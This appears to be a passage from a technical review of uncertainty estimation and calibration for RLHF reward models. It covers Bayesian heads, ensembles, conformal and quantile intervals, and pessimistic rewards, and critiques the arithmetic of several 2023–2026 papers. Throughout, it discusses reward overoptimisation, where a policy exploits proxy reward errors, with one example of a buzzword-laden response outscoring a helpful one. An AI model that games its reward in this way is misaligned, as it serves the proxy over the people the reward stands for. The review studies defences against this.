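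Yang and colleagues tested it on best-of-n sampling with a 7-billion-parameter gold model from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. For each training prompt, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated two responses and the gold model chose between them. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on these choices. The language model then generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 validation prompts, enough for best-of-n sampling up to a KL divergence of about 8.4. They selected responses by the proxy's mean minus k times either the standard deviation or the variance, for several values of k.

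With the plain proxy, the gold score fell once n became large. Both kinds of penalty helped considerably at large n, and they performed similarly. A plain ensemble of proxies clearly beat the single proxy, and adding Laplace-LoRA improved the ensemble further.

This is good evidence that the variance contains some useful information about errors, though only in a small simulation. Yang and colleagues plot their results for several values of k, and a developer without a gold model would need another way to choose k. Yang and colleagues also claim the same benefit for reinforcement learning in their conclusion, but their results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

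Their formula for the combined ensemble underestimates its ignorance. They treat the members' posteriors as independent and use the variance of the average reward, (1/K²) Σ Λ_k, where Λ_k is member k's Laplace variance. If the three heads from the earlier example had Laplace variances of 0.25, 0.36 and 0.49, this formula would give 0.12, while the split of total variance would give 0.71. Both parts of that split would be epistemic here, because a Laplace variance measures ignorance, not disagreement between annotators. The formula leaves out disagreement between members, and its result keeps shrinking as members are added, even though they all learn from the same data. It might still rank responses well.

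### A posterior over one preference

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put a posterior on the probability that one response beats another, rather than on the model's weights. Their variational in-context reward model (ICRM) takes example comparisons as extra input, so a user can change its scoring criteria without retraining it.

For each response, the model outputs a utility u and a confidence s. The posterior for the probability that A beats B is a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1:

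Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ), with μ = sigmoid(u_A − u_B) and τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1

The mean μ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and the concentration τ sets the width of the distribution around it. With μ = 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.14 for τ = 10 and 0.05 for τ = 100.

The exact posterior is intractable, so training uses variational inference, which fits the Beta distribution by minimising a loss. If P is the unknown probability that the preferred response wins, the loss is the average of −log P under the Beta distribution plus λ/N times its KL divergence from a uniform distribution. The divergence term keeps the model from becoming infinitely confident. Hong and colleagues prove that the best output for a single labelled pair is Beta(1 + N/λ, 1). With λ = 0.1 and one example in the input (N = 1), this is Beta(11, 1), which has a mean of 0.92 and a concentration of 12,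 as if ten annotators had all made the same choice.

But the optimal concentration, 2 + N/λ, is the same for every prompt, because it depends only on the prior and on settings that the developer and user choose. If 70% of annotators prefer A, for example, the best output is Beta(8, 4), which also has a concentration of 12. Any difference in the confidence output between familiar and unfamiliar prompts, or between pairs that annotators agree on and pairs that divide them, must therefore come from imperfect training.

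Most of the results concern the mean. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that uses no examples. Hong and colleagues also reversed a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model reversed the same fraction of its choices on new pairs. The two fractions differed by an average of 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64. They call this calibration, but it doesn't involve the confidence output. In a similar test on other data with 32 examples, the gap was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model that also used examples, 0.25 for ICRM without the divergence term and 0.10 with it, so the pull towards the prior is what reduced the gap.

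Hong and colleagues used the confidence output in one reinforcement learning experiment on mathematics, where the reward was softplus(s) × u. The trained model solved 53.8% of problems on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 51.4% for a Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4% for a program that checked the final answers. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score to 50.2%. They call this reward a heuristic. Its ranking of responses can change when the same constant is added to every utility u, even though the predicted preferences stay the same. For example, utilities of 1 and 2 with softplus confidences of 3 and 1 give rewards of 3 and 2, but subtracting 3 from both utilities changes the rewards to −6 and −1, which reverses their order.

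### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods by their cost, by what their uncertainty captures and by what they assume.

| Method | Extra cost | What the uncertainty captures | Main assumption | What "Bayesian" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Gaussian members, as in URME | One full model per member | Label spread and disagreement between members | Members differ where data are thin | No posterior, an ensemble |
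| BRME | Small heads and a second training stage | Differences between students of one teacher | A small standard deviation marks a reliable head | No posterior, an ensemble |
| Laplace on a linear head | One matrix and a short calculation per response | Lack of comparisons along each direction of the embedding | The embedding contains the relevant features | An approximate posterior over the head's weights |
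| Laplace-LoRA | Curvature of the adapter weights and a gradient per response | Lack of data to determine the adapter weights | The network is nearly linear around the trained weights | An approximate posterior over the adapter weights |
| ICRM | Longer inputs and special training | Uncertainty about one preference, with a width set mostly by λ and N | The Beta form and a uniform prior | An approximate posterior over a preference probability |

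The Laplace method on a linear head is the easiest to add to a finished reward model because the language model needs no retraining and the Hessian H takes up 67 megabytes in single precision for embeddings of length 4,096. The method measures only epistemic uncertainty, the kind a developer needs when deciding which comparisons to collect next.

Only an ensemble of Gaussian heads measures both annotator disagreement and the model's uncertainty from limited data, and only if each head learns from individual ratings with the likelihood loss. Separate LoRA adapters, each trained on its own resample of the data, are a reasonable compromise between full models and linear heads. No method in *RewardUQ*'s comparison was best in every setting, so an option that needs less compute is worth trying before a large ensemble.

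## Checking and improving calibration

A developer can check a reward model only against people's recorded judgments, such as choices between two responses or ratings of one. If a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 1,000 preferences, about 800 should match the choices people made. A model trained on comparisons infers a hidden quantity, the latent reward, from those choices. Developers can't check the variance of that reward directly because nobody observes it.

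Good preference probabilities don't show that the variance is correct. Comparisons don't determine the scale of a Gaussian model, so two versions whose variances differ by a factor of four can get the same result in any test of their preference probabilities.

If each held-out response has several ratings, a developer can group the responses by predicted variance and compare each group's predicted variance with the spread of each response's ratings. The spread around the ratings' own average measures disagreement, while the distance from the predicted mean also includes the error in that mean. For example, ratings of 2, 4, 4 and 2 have a variance of 1 around their average of 3, but their average squared distance from a predicted mean of 2 is 2.

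### Measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. Sort the predictions into bins of similar probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 0.6, of which 57% are correct, and 40 at 0.9, of which 75% are correct. The gaps are 0.03 and 0.15, so

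ECE = 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.078

Some of this could be chance, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.045 on a test with so few predictions.

A model can also have an ECE of zero and be useless. About 64% of the 100 predictions are correct, so a model that gave every pair a probability of 0.642 would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between pairs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. It is lower for models that are both calibrated and able to tell more likely outcomes from less likely ones. The original model scores 0.232, the constant model 0.230, and a model that gave the two groups their true frequencies of 0.57 and 0.75 would score 0.222.

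Interval coverage is the share of held-out ratings that fall inside the predicted intervals. For a Gaussian head, the 90% interval is μ ± 1.645σ. An interval that spans the whole rating scale contains every rating, so coverage is informative only alongside the average interval width.

Another common test discards the most uncertain cases and measures accuracy on the rest. It shows whether the uncertainty is useful for filtering, but not whether it is calibrated, because the result depends only on how the uncertainties rank the cases. Multiplying every standard deviation by ten would make the intervals ten times as wide but leave this accuracy unchanged.

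### What RewardUQ compared

The broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models is *RewardUQ*, which came out of ETH Zurich in February 2026. It covers four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small multi-layer heads on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks, on a model trained with DPO
- a Bayesian linear head with the Laplace approximation

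Each method gives a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval is r ± βu. Suppose the intervals for responses A and B are 1 ± 0.4 and 0 ± 0.4. The gap between the rewards could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8, so the probability of preferring A lies between 55% and 86%. The expected bound calibration error penalises a bound only when the observed frequency falls outside it. If people chose A in 75% of such cases, the error would be zero. If they chose A in 50%, the lower bound would be 0.05 too high. *RewardUQ* also counts every pair in reverse order, and the lower bound of 14% for preferring B holds, so the error would be 0.025.

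*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident when the two intervals don't overlap, as in this example. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, CT and CF are how many of each are confident, and α is 0.2. A model with 80 correct predictions (40 confident) and 20 wrong ones (4 confident) scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

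The same model could raise its score to 0.40 by setting all its uncertainties to zero, because every prediction would then count as confident. *RewardUQ* partly guards against this by setting limits of 0.05 on ECE and 0.01 on the bound error before it ranks hyperparameters. But with zero-width intervals the bound error is half the ECE, so a model with an overall ECE below 0.02 would still pass. Which predictions count as confident also depends on β, which is 2 for the multi-layer heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

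The researchers tuned the methods on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training pairs, and trained them on two others with about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They tested everything on RewardBench. The base models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more compute.

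The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the multi-layer heads on UltraFeedback. The size and starting point of the base model mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

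Expected calibration error (ECE) was usually below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. The main exception was the multi-layer ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the bound error rose sharply. A developer choosing between methods should probably try a better base model first.

The comparison doesn't include Gaussian mean-variance heads, so it doesn't show whether their variances are calibrated. It also doesn't include reinforcement learning, so a high ranking score may not lead to less overoptimisation.

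### Soft labels from several annotators

Calibration across many pairs can hide errors on individual pairs. Suppose annotators unanimously prefer the first response in half of a group of pairs and split evenly on the other half. A model that predicts a 75% preference for the first response in every pair has an ECE of zero, but each prediction is off by 25 points. Detecting this requires soft labels from several annotators per pair, because hard labels record only the winner.

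*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that hard labels turn preferences of 51% and 99% into the same training signal, and recommends the Brier score as a training loss because it preserves the difference. The labels probably matter more than the loss, because with soft labels the usual log loss also reaches its minimum when the prediction equals the annotators' split.

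Hard labels also cause problems when recalibrating a trained model. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides every reward gap d by one number T, so the preference probability becomes sigmoid(d/T). Suppose a model has a gap of 2 on every pair, so it predicts 88%, but only 70% of annotators agree with it each time. If the labels come from majority votes, the model ranks every pair correctly, so the best T approaches zero and the predictions approach 100%. With soft labels, the best T is 2.36, which gives the correct 70%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) proves that, in general, fitting T to the full distribution of votes finds the temperature whose predictions are closest to that distribution in KL divergence.

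*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the effect of calibrating ordinary classifiers on hard labels. On a language-inference test, the same trained BERT-large model had a Brier score of 0.318 against the annotators' distribution when calibrated on hard labels, and 0.265 when calibrated on the distribution itself. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on a reward model with a variance output, but the arithmetic above applies to any model that predicts preferences.

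Most preference datasets have too few annotators per pair for this. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead collected ten annotations for each of 1,000 evaluation prompts by having Gemini 2.5 Flash play randomly chosen personas. This method is cheap, but it measures how much Gemini's answers vary between personas. A developer would still need some human votes to find out whether people disagree about the same pairs.

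### Rescaling on held-out data

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it works with fairly little data. In the ECE example, T = 2 turns the prediction of 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.6 into 0.55, which lowers the ECE from 0.078 to 0.012. The ECE doesn't reach zero because the 0.6 group needed a smaller correction. Scaling doesn't change which response in each pair scores higher, so accuracy stays the same.

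The test data must be separate from the data used to fit T. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a temperature for each model on 11,026 preference pairs and tests on 11,535 others with different prompts. Separate prompts matter because pairs that share a prompt tend to share errors.

In a Gaussian comparison model, dividing every gap between mean rewards by T changes the probabilities in the same way as multiplying every standard deviation by T. So a developer who rescales the standard deviations can't assume they now measure disagreement correctly, since shrinking the means instead would have fixed the probabilities equally well.

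Platt scaling adds an offset and predicts the probability that a single response is good as sigmoid(a·r + b), so it requires labels for whether individual responses are good, not just comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that one fit may not suit every kind of prompt, because the same reward can mean different things for code and for creative writing. It also warns that the fit goes out of date as rewards shift during reinforcement learning.

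When held-out ratings are available, a developer can use them to rescale the variances. For each rating, the developer divides the squared error (y − μ)² by the predicted variance σ². The average of these ratios is the factor c that minimises the Gaussian likelihood loss when all the variances are multiplied by it. If four responses have predicted variances of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 and squared errors of 1, 2, 2 and 4, the ratios are 2, 4, 2 and 2. Their average is 2.5, so every variance should be multiplied by 2.5, which makes every standard deviation about 1.6 times as large.

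A single variance near zero can ruin this estimate, so the variance floor should be in place before rescaling. Rescaling by a single factor also can't help if the model assigns its large variances to the wrong responses.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses held-out errors to set the width of the interval, so unlike rescaling a Gaussian, it doesn't assume the errors follow a bell curve.

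1. Set aside n responses with ratings that the model hasn't seen in training.
2. For each one, compute the score |y − μ| / σ.
3. Sort the scores. For 90% coverage, take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new response, use the interval μ ± qσ.

With 99 calibration responses, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 2.1, a response with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 gets the interval 1.95 to 4.05, compared with 2.18 to 3.82 under the Gaussian formula.

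The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If the new response comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the reward model is poor, though the intervals will be wide. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint distribution.

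The 90% coverage is an average over all cases. Coverage could be 100% on the easiest 80% of prompts and 50% on the rest. Coverage is also defined by the ratings people would give, so if the annotators share a bias, the interval will cover the biased rating.

Optimising against the reward model breaks exchangeability. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and the model's errors are independent normal draws whose standard deviation σ it predicts perfectly. For a randomly chosen response, the interval of ±1.645σ covers the true quality 90% of the time. But best-of-16 sampling picks the response with the largest upward error, which exceeds 1.645σ in 56% of cases, so coverage for the chosen response falls to 44%. Reinforcement learning also selects for upward errors, and it can produce responses unlike any in the calibration set.

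Weighted conformal prediction partly fixes this by giving more weight to the calibration responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. Each weight is a density ratio, the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old source. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that such ratios are generally hard to compute for sequences, except with models that generate text one token at a time. Even then, the weights can be so extreme that a few responses determine the interval. For example, if each token of a 500-token response is 1% more probable under the current policy, the response gets a weight of about 145. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses a variant designed to make the weights more stable.

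Collecting fresh ratings for the current policy's responses is simpler. With 100 ratings, a developer can estimate coverage with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which would easily reveal a drop from 90% to 44%.

### Quantile reward models

A developer can also build conformal intervals from predicted quantiles, which can represent two-peaked ratings as well as lopsided ones. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes the forerunner of current quantile reward models. The model uses a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model and predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and code style. A gating network then weights the attributes according to the prompt.

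The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts a single value per attribute. That gap is within the benchmark's sampling error of about half a point. Dorka also trained a language model with a reward that penalises low quantiles, which raised the low quantiles without lowering the average reward. But Dorka measured this with the same reward model used in training, so the result doesn't show that people would have disliked fewer of the responses.

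The model also loses some of the shape that quantiles can represent when it combines attributes, because it averages their values at each quantile. If one attribute is certainly 0 and another is certainly 1, with equal weights, a mixture would have peaks at 0 and 1, but averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 with certainty. The method has no conformal step either, and Dorka intends it to capture only aleatoric uncertainty.

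The quantile model by Pan and colleagues (June 2026) adds the conformal step. Its K + 1 quantiles divide the reward scale into K slices, each of which should contain the rating with probability 1/K. Suppose K = 4 and the quantiles are 0, 2, 2.6, 3 and 4. The shortest slice is 2.6 to 3, the shortest run of two slices is 2 to 3, and the shortest run of three is 2 to 4. If the rating is 4, the first of these runs to contain it has three slices, so its score is 3. Calibration sorts these scores as in the standard method and picks a number of slices, m. The interval for each new response is then the shortest run of m slices for that response.

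Pan and colleagues prove that the intervals reach the desired coverage on average. They also prove that coverage approaches that level for each kind of response as the dataset grows, provided the estimated quantiles converge to the true ones and the distribution of ratings has a single peak.

The proof of average coverage also requires the shortest run of slices at each length to contain the shortest runs at smaller lengths, which can fail when ratings have two peaks. Suppose the quantiles are 0.4, 0.5, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The shortest slice is 0.4–0.5, but the shortest run of two is 2.5–3.5. A calibration rating in 0.4–0.5 gets a score of 1, but the two-slice interval misses it. Divisive responses are the most likely to have two peaks, so the guarantee is weakest where a measure of disagreement would be most useful. Taking the union of the shortest runs of every length up to m would restore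 the guarantee.

At level 0, the pinball loss is zero for any prediction below all the ratings, so the loss doesn't determine how low that quantile goes, or, similarly, how high the highest quantile goes. Limiting both to the ends of the rating scale fixes this.

### What the quantile model's results measure

Pan and colleagues tested the model on three datasets, using 20% of each training set for calibration. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, on the half of the test set where each method is most certain.

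| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The model also has the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the target is the severity of harm, its error is 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the next best.

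These are all measures of accuracy after discarding uncertain cases. Pan and colleagues list better calibration among their results, but they don't report the coverage or width of the intervals, which the conformal step is supposed to improve. Their figures also imply that ratings in the chosen half of UltraFeedback have a variance of about 1.9, compared with 3.4 in a random half, so part of the drop in squared error comes from the chosen half being easier to predict. R² partly corrects for this, and the model still has the best R².

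### Reweighting GRPO by interval width

Pan and colleagues designed the intervals for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates a group of responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

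In one example, a helpful response to a request for a brief tip scores 8, while a long response full of buzzwords scores 20. The mean score of the group of four responses is 9, so the helpful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66.

Their method treats the interval width as noise in the reward and reduces the weight of noisy responses:

noise variance of response i = (width_i / z)², where z = 1.645 for a 90% interval

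signal variance = group variance − average noise variance, but not below zero

advantage_i = [signal / (signal + noise_i)] × (r_i − mean) / √signal

A small constant added to the signal variance prevents division by zero.

Suppose the other two responses in the example score 5 and 3, which closely reproduces the published advantages, and the interval is 20 wide for the odd response and 2 wide for the others. The noise variances are then about 148 and 1.5, and the signal variance is 5.4. The odd response's advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.17, as intended. But the helpful response's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.34, so training lowers its probability more strongly than before.

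This happens because the formula still subtracts the ordinary mean, which the odd response has pulled up to 9. A mean that used the same reliability weights would be about 5.6, and the helpful response would be above it. The reweighting keeps the policy from copying the odd response, but protecting the helpful response also requires a weighted mean.

The noise formula also seems to double the standard deviation. A 90% Gaussian interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the width by only 1.645, which makes the variance four times too large. When the rewards in a group are close together, the average noise can then exceed the group variance. This shrinks all the advantages to nearly zero, so the model learns almost nothing from that prompt.

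Pan and colleagues report no reinforcement learning runs, so neither problem could have shown up in their results. They acknowledge that a severe shift in the responses could make the intervals unreliable, and *Range-GRPO* also notes that their calibration doesn't correct for this shift.

### Measuring the target by sampling

In mathematics, a developer can measure what the reward model is meant to predict. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and one natural target for the score is the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer from that step. The developer can estimate this probability by generating several continuations from the step and counting how many end correctly. Unlike human opinion, the probability has a definite value, and sampling more continuations makes the estimate as precise as compute allows.

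A calibrated probability helps in deciding how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting at least one correct solution with probability C takes log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) attempts. For C = 99%, that is 7 attempts when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1. If a model predicts 0.5 but the true value is 0.1, seven attempts produce a correct solution only 52% of the time. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) therefore trained process reward models to predict a low quantile of the success probability instead of its mean, so that hard problems get enough attempts.

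Separately trained quantiles can cross, so that the predicted 80% quantile is lower than the 70% one. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) replaced them with one continuous curve. Their method, conditional optimal transport, learns an increasing function from the original scores to success probabilities, with the reward model's hidden state as an extra input. The quantiles can't cross because the function never decreases, and a developer can get any quantile from the curve without retraining.

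The training data consisted of steps from 500 problems in the MATH dataset, with eight continuations per step. A step with a 5% chance of success fails all eight times in 66% of cases, so many difficult steps look impossible in the training data.

The table shows the ECE for two language models, R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. AIME is a set of 90 harder competition problems that were not used for calibration.

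| Process reward model | Language model and test | Uncalibrated | Quantile regression | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM | Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| Qwen-PRM | Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME | 0.564 | 0.473 | 0.301 |
| Qwen-PRM | R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| Qwen-PRM | R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.770 | 0.433 | 0.423 |
| Math-Shepherd | R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.220 | 0.444 | 0.550 |

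The MATH500 results, which look excellent, include the problems used for training. On AIME, the calibrated Qwen-PRM is still off by 30 to 42 percentage points for these two models. Calibration made Math-Shepherd's AIME predictions worse. Averaged over six language models, the Brier score rose by 52% with optimal transport and 62% with quantile regression. Ma and colleagues note that their method depends on how well the original reward model ranks solutions and is sensitive to changes in the problems.

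The comparison between optimal transport and quantile regression isn't quite even. To compute ECE and the Brier score, Ma and colleagues use the mean of the optimal transport distribution but the median from quantile regression. The mean minimises the expected Brier score, so optimal transport has an advantage whenever the distribution is skewed.

Calibration on one set of problems didn't carry over reliably to harder ones, even though the target was measurable. But here a developer can recalibrate without annotators by sampling new continuations on the harder problems, as long as the correct answers are known. A reward model for helpfulness would need new human ratings each time the policy's responses changed.

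## Using the variance in selection, training and data collection

If the variance is reasonably calibrated, a developer can use it to subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards. The developer can also filter out uncertain examples, send them to a stronger judge or ask people to label them.

| Use | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise | A language model trains against a fixed reward model, or best-of-n sampling picks its answers | Good but unusual answers lose out |
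| Filter | There are more training pairs than the run needs | Difficult topics disappear from the data |
| Send to a judge | A better judge exists but is too slow to score everything | Extra computation and delay |
| Ask for labels | Annotators are available and the reward model can train again | Annotators' time |

Epistemic uncertainty is the right kind to use for penalties, judges and collecting new labels. Filtering can use epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, as Lou and colleagues argued when they kept only the least uncertain half of their training pairs.

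### Why label collection seeks uncertainty and training avoids it

Suppose a reward model gives an unusual response a score of 4, but the true quality could be anywhere from 2 to 6. If an annotator rates the response, the reward model can learn from the rating whether it is high or low, and a bad response uses only one label. But if we train the language model on the score of 4 and the true quality is 2, each update makes the bad response more likely, and nothing in the training corrects the score.

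A developer who alternates between collecting labels and training therefore needs to favour responses with uncertain rewards when choosing what to label, and penalise them when choosing what to reinforce.

### Deriving the pessimistic reward

The size of the penalty is usually set by trial and error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives it from the strength of the KL penalty, written β in the paper and η in our first section.

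Let p be the reward model's distribution over the reward of one response. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of [ average reward under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ]

The best Q multiplies p by e^(−r/β) and rescales it. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this lowers the mean by some amount δ and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two such distributions is δ²/(2σ²), so the total is

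μ − δ + βδ²/(2σ²)

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = σ²/β. Substituting this back gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

The penalty is larger when β is small, because a small β lets the language model move far from its starting point, where errors in the reward do more damage. Suppose response A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and response B has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

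| Response | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 − 1 = 2.00 | 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 |
| B | 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25 | 2.5 − 0.06 = 2.44 |

The cautious choice is B at β = 0.5 and A at β = 2. The two responses tie at β = 0.75.

With β = 1, the formula subtracts half the variance. This is the same penalty that reversed a ranking when a comparison-trained model's rewards were halved. Halving β along with the rewards preserves the ranking, because β is in the same units as the reward. But a value of β tuned for one comparison-trained model may be wrong for another.

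The negative sign comes from the adversary, and probability theory alone doesn't require such pessimism. *A Unifying Lens* also gives a Bayesian derivation, in which a response's original probability is multiplied by the average of e^(r/β) over its possible rewards. A reward above the mean raises this average more than a reward equally far below the mean lowers it, so uncertainty raises the adjusted reward to μ + σ²/(2β). A developer who maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty gets μ, with no adjustment for uncertainty.

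The case for pessimism is that the highest predicted means for unfamiliar text tend to be too high, because a network doesn't automatically pull its predictions for such text towards typical quality. If μ were the correct average given all the evidence, for odd responses as well as ordinary ones, the responses with the highest μ would be as good as predicted on average. The paper offers theory but no experiments, so it doesn't show that its penalty is the right size.

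### The ensemble mean and minimum as limits

For distributions that aren't normal, the same argument gives

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over p. For an ensemble with rewards R₁ to R_K, this becomes −β log((1/K) Σ e^(−Rᵢ/β)). When β is very large, every exponent is close to zero and the expression approaches the plain average of the rewards. When β is close to zero, the lowest reward dominates the sum and the expression approaches the minimum.

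The three heads from the earlier example predicted rewards of 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0, with an average of 1.8 and a sample variance of 0.52.

| β | Exact formula | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −0.80 |

At β = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives a reward far below any head's prediction. The paper warns about this but still recommends the Gaussian formula as a default, because small ensembles give little information about the distribution's shape beyond its variance. For small β, the exact formula seems safer because its result can't fall below the ensemble's lowest prediction, though with few members it tends to be somewhat too high.

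### What conservative ensembles achieved in 2023

Before this derivation, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had compared the average, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model that labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained five proxy models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same data with different random seeds.

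In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules beat a single proxy, raising the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the gold score has its zero, so the shape of the curves is more informative. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when responses were selected by the average, but not when they were selected by the minimum or the variance penalty. One badly wrong member can raise the average, but the minimum is too high only if every member's score is too high.

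In PPO, taking the minimum reward or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to either method eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that the final gold score was clearly lower. Both methods still helped when the proxy had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the language model.

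Later evidence on ensembles, including *Helping or Herding?* and the PPO experiment by Sun and colleagues, is less favourable. In addition, the 2023 experiments reversed labels at random, so the errors had no consistent pattern that all five proxies could learn.

### Restricting movement where the reward is uncertain

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and limit how far training moves the language model. In a short talk, *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan (2024) proposed limiting movement in directions where the reward model is unsure.

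The idea came from training ten reward models on the same data and finding that they disagreed on how to score an ordinary answer about who created Superman. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024, since revised), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan describe the models as linear heads on one shared 2-billion-parameter language model, trained on about 50,000 preference pairs. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance between heads was 3.8 to 5.1 depending on the type of prompt, which is a standard deviation of about 2.

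Much of this disagreement is harmless. For reasoning prompts, the variance of the preferred response's reward averaged 4.71, but the variance of the reward gap between the two responses averaged only 0.09, because the heads differed mainly by constants that cancel in a comparison. For chat prompts, the variance of the gap was 2.37, so the heads did disagree about preferences.

A simulation illustrates the danger of ignoring such disagreement. It uses a three-armed bandit, a choice between three options with unknown rewards. The worst option has a very noisy reward estimate, and the other two have accurate ones. The starting policy picks each option a third of the time. Over 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, a policy trained on the estimates alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy. Taking the variances into account reduced that chance to 0.15%. That would be 1.5 cases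 in 1,000, so the figure presumably comes from a fitted curve. The example favours the method because the worst option is also the noisiest and the simulation supplies the exact variances.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) applies the idea to language models by multiplying the KL penalty by the variance of each response's reward. The optimal policy then multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/(βσ²)), which in effect divides the reward by its variance.

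Eighty policies were trained with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model. Average true reward was statistically the same for both methods, but it varied less among the variance-aware policies. With GPT-2 and the ten-head ensemble, 5% of the variance-aware policies did worse than the starting model, compared with 29% of the ordinary PPO policies. In the other six combinations, the share was between 5 and 29 percentage points lower with the variance-aware method.

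Only the GPT-2 experiment used a learned variance. In the other six, a large language model gave an interval of plausible scores for each response, the program drew the reward at random from that interval, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The variance was therefore correct by construction. Ordinary PPO used a KL penalty with a fixed weight of 1, so wherever variances were above 1, the new method's penalty was not only uneven but also stronger. A run with a uniformly stronger penalty would separate the two effects.

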